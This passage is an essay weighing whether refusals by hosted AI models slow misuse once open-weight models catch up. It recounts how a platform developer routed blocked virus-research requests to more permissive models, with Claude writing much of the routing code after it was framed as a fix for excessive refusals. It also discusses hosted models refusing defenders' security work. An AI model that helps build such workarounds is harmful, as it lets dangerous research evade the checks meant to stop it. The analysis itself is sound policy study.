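The example leaves out two important possibilities. First, people who are refused might wait. If requests arrive evenly over the four months and everyone tries again afterwards, refusals delay each person by two months on average and prevent nothing permanently. Second, another host might have an equally capable model and answer the requests that the first host refuses. How far open models lag would then hardly matter, because the misuser would already have a substitute.

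### Researchers whom Claude refused

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several people who made biology requests that Anthropic's filters blocked or would have blocked. They were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm. But their research could have made viruses more dangerous, so the cases give a rare look at what people do after a refusal.

In May, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the US was using Claude to help plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The conversations included thousands of messages over several weeks. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, and then Haiku 4.5 once Sonnet 4 was no longer available, because the filters on Anthropic's stronger models robustly block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and helped much less than a more capable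 Claude would have.

This is good evidence that refusals can reduce the help a project gets without stopping it. It also suggests that people don't always switch to open-weight models immediately. The researcher kept using two of Anthropic's weaker models even though Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model, had been available since April. However, Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, so the researcher may have been using other models as well.

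The refusals may have limited the help only because the models still available were weak. As open-weight models improve, a blocked researcher will have better alternatives, and the same refusal will have less effect. The estimate of how much Claude helped also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its filters work and has published no transcripts that an outside biologist could check.

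The second case is more favourable to the sceptic. A platform that served dozens of life scientists sent Claude a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have looked for changes that help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and evade immunity. Anthropic's filter blocked all the related exchanges. The platform's developer knew customers disliked such refusals and built a fallback that sent the requests to a competitor's model.

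Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer returned within days and then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. One of the developer's tests failed if a prohibited request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the routing code, which the developer had presented as a remedy for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit some of the resulting research papers and other materials.

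The refusals had mostly moved the dangerous requests to other companies, which shows that the most permissive capable host can undo the effect of a stricter host's refusals. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the permissive models had open weights or how useful their answers were, so the case doesn't show that open models make refusals futile.

But the refusal was still useful, because the blocked application led Anthropic to investigate the platform, take down part of its network with partners' help, and warn other AI companies and governments. If the scientists had used an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody would have received a warning.

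A third case involved no refusals. A reseller's customer took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, with Claude Opus 5. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but knowing what such a gene does could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic concludes that hosts should combine filters with programmes that give vetted users access to advanced biology. Wider refusals would mostly affect harmless work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

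### Whether the months are worth the cost

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before open models catch up an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what misusers will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by better securing critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She therefore supports modest delays, but opposes indefinite attempts to stop a capability from spreading. Once someone has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, so governments would have to monitor more and more people with less and less success.

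Toner thinks a refusal can be worthwhile even if it only delays someone. The best objection is that the delay may be too short or that nobody will use it, and she accepts that it could be too short to prevent serious harm. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells models, but the warning comes from AISI, which does not. About four months separated Mythos Preview from GLM-5.3. A browser company can fix many flaws in that time, but a small hospital may not even have replaced its old software. *AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate* says that society has no plan for defending itself against many of the most serious risks from open models. If that remains true, delay will achieve much less than Toner hopes.

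In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restricting access gains a few months at most, and that governments should invest in resilience instead. For biology, they point to the steps after someone gets information from a model, such as obtaining materials and equipment. Screening and tracking at those steps work whether the information came from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook.

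That is a strong argument against relying on refusals alone. But resilience takes time to build, and the months that Kapoor and Narayanan consider minor can be used to build it. They concede that limiting access might help in the short run. They also mainly object to government control over what companies may release, and a company can refuse dangerous requests on its own model without the licensing system they fear.

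AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) goes further and argues for open models as capable as the best closed ones, because otherwise everyone would depend on a few companies for an essential technology. It concedes that closed models' safeguards measurably lower several risks, but says that model developers should share the work of prevention with others, such as the companies that sell dangerous materials. Part of its case was that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage, which was easier to defend in August 2025 than after the hacking results of 2026. Its concern about dependence is still reasonable and is a reason to accept some risk from open models, but it doesn't give hosts a reason to drop refusals.

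Hadley also favours open weights, though he warns about models stripped of their refusals. He wants developers to build refusals so deeply into a model that removing them would destroy its useful abilities, but says no open-weight laboratory has convincingly shown how to do this. Until one does, refusals on hosted models offer protection that open releases can't.

Ng objects that refusals harm defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with a commercially hosted model, but the model refused on safety grounds. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, so it didn't have to send stolen credentials or other sensitive data to anyone else. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (Ng, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused security requests from Ng's own team.

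Forward Future's *The Refusal Nobody Tests For* gives the best reply, even though its author generally distrusts restrictions on markets. If a filter can't tell a defender from an attacker, an open model can't either, so it will help both. A host can at least verify a security team and relax the filter for it. But a company that isn't already verified when it discovers a break-in may not have time to apply.

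Strict filters can also let a company sell a model it would otherwise withhold. Understanding AI explains that Fable 5, with its safeguards off, has the same hacking ability as the restricted Claude Mythos. Without the filters, many of the people they annoy would have had no access to a model of Fable's class.

Sacks's remark is most persuasive when read literally, as a claim about tasks that Chinese models already handle. As open models catch up on a task, refusing it does less to stop attackers but still obstructs defenders. The remark gives hosts no reason to help with tasks that open models can't yet do. In July 2026, a host had little to gain by refusing to analyse Hugging Face's logs, since GLM-5.2 could do that, but it had good reason to refuse to write the Chrome exploits that Kimi K3 had failed to write.
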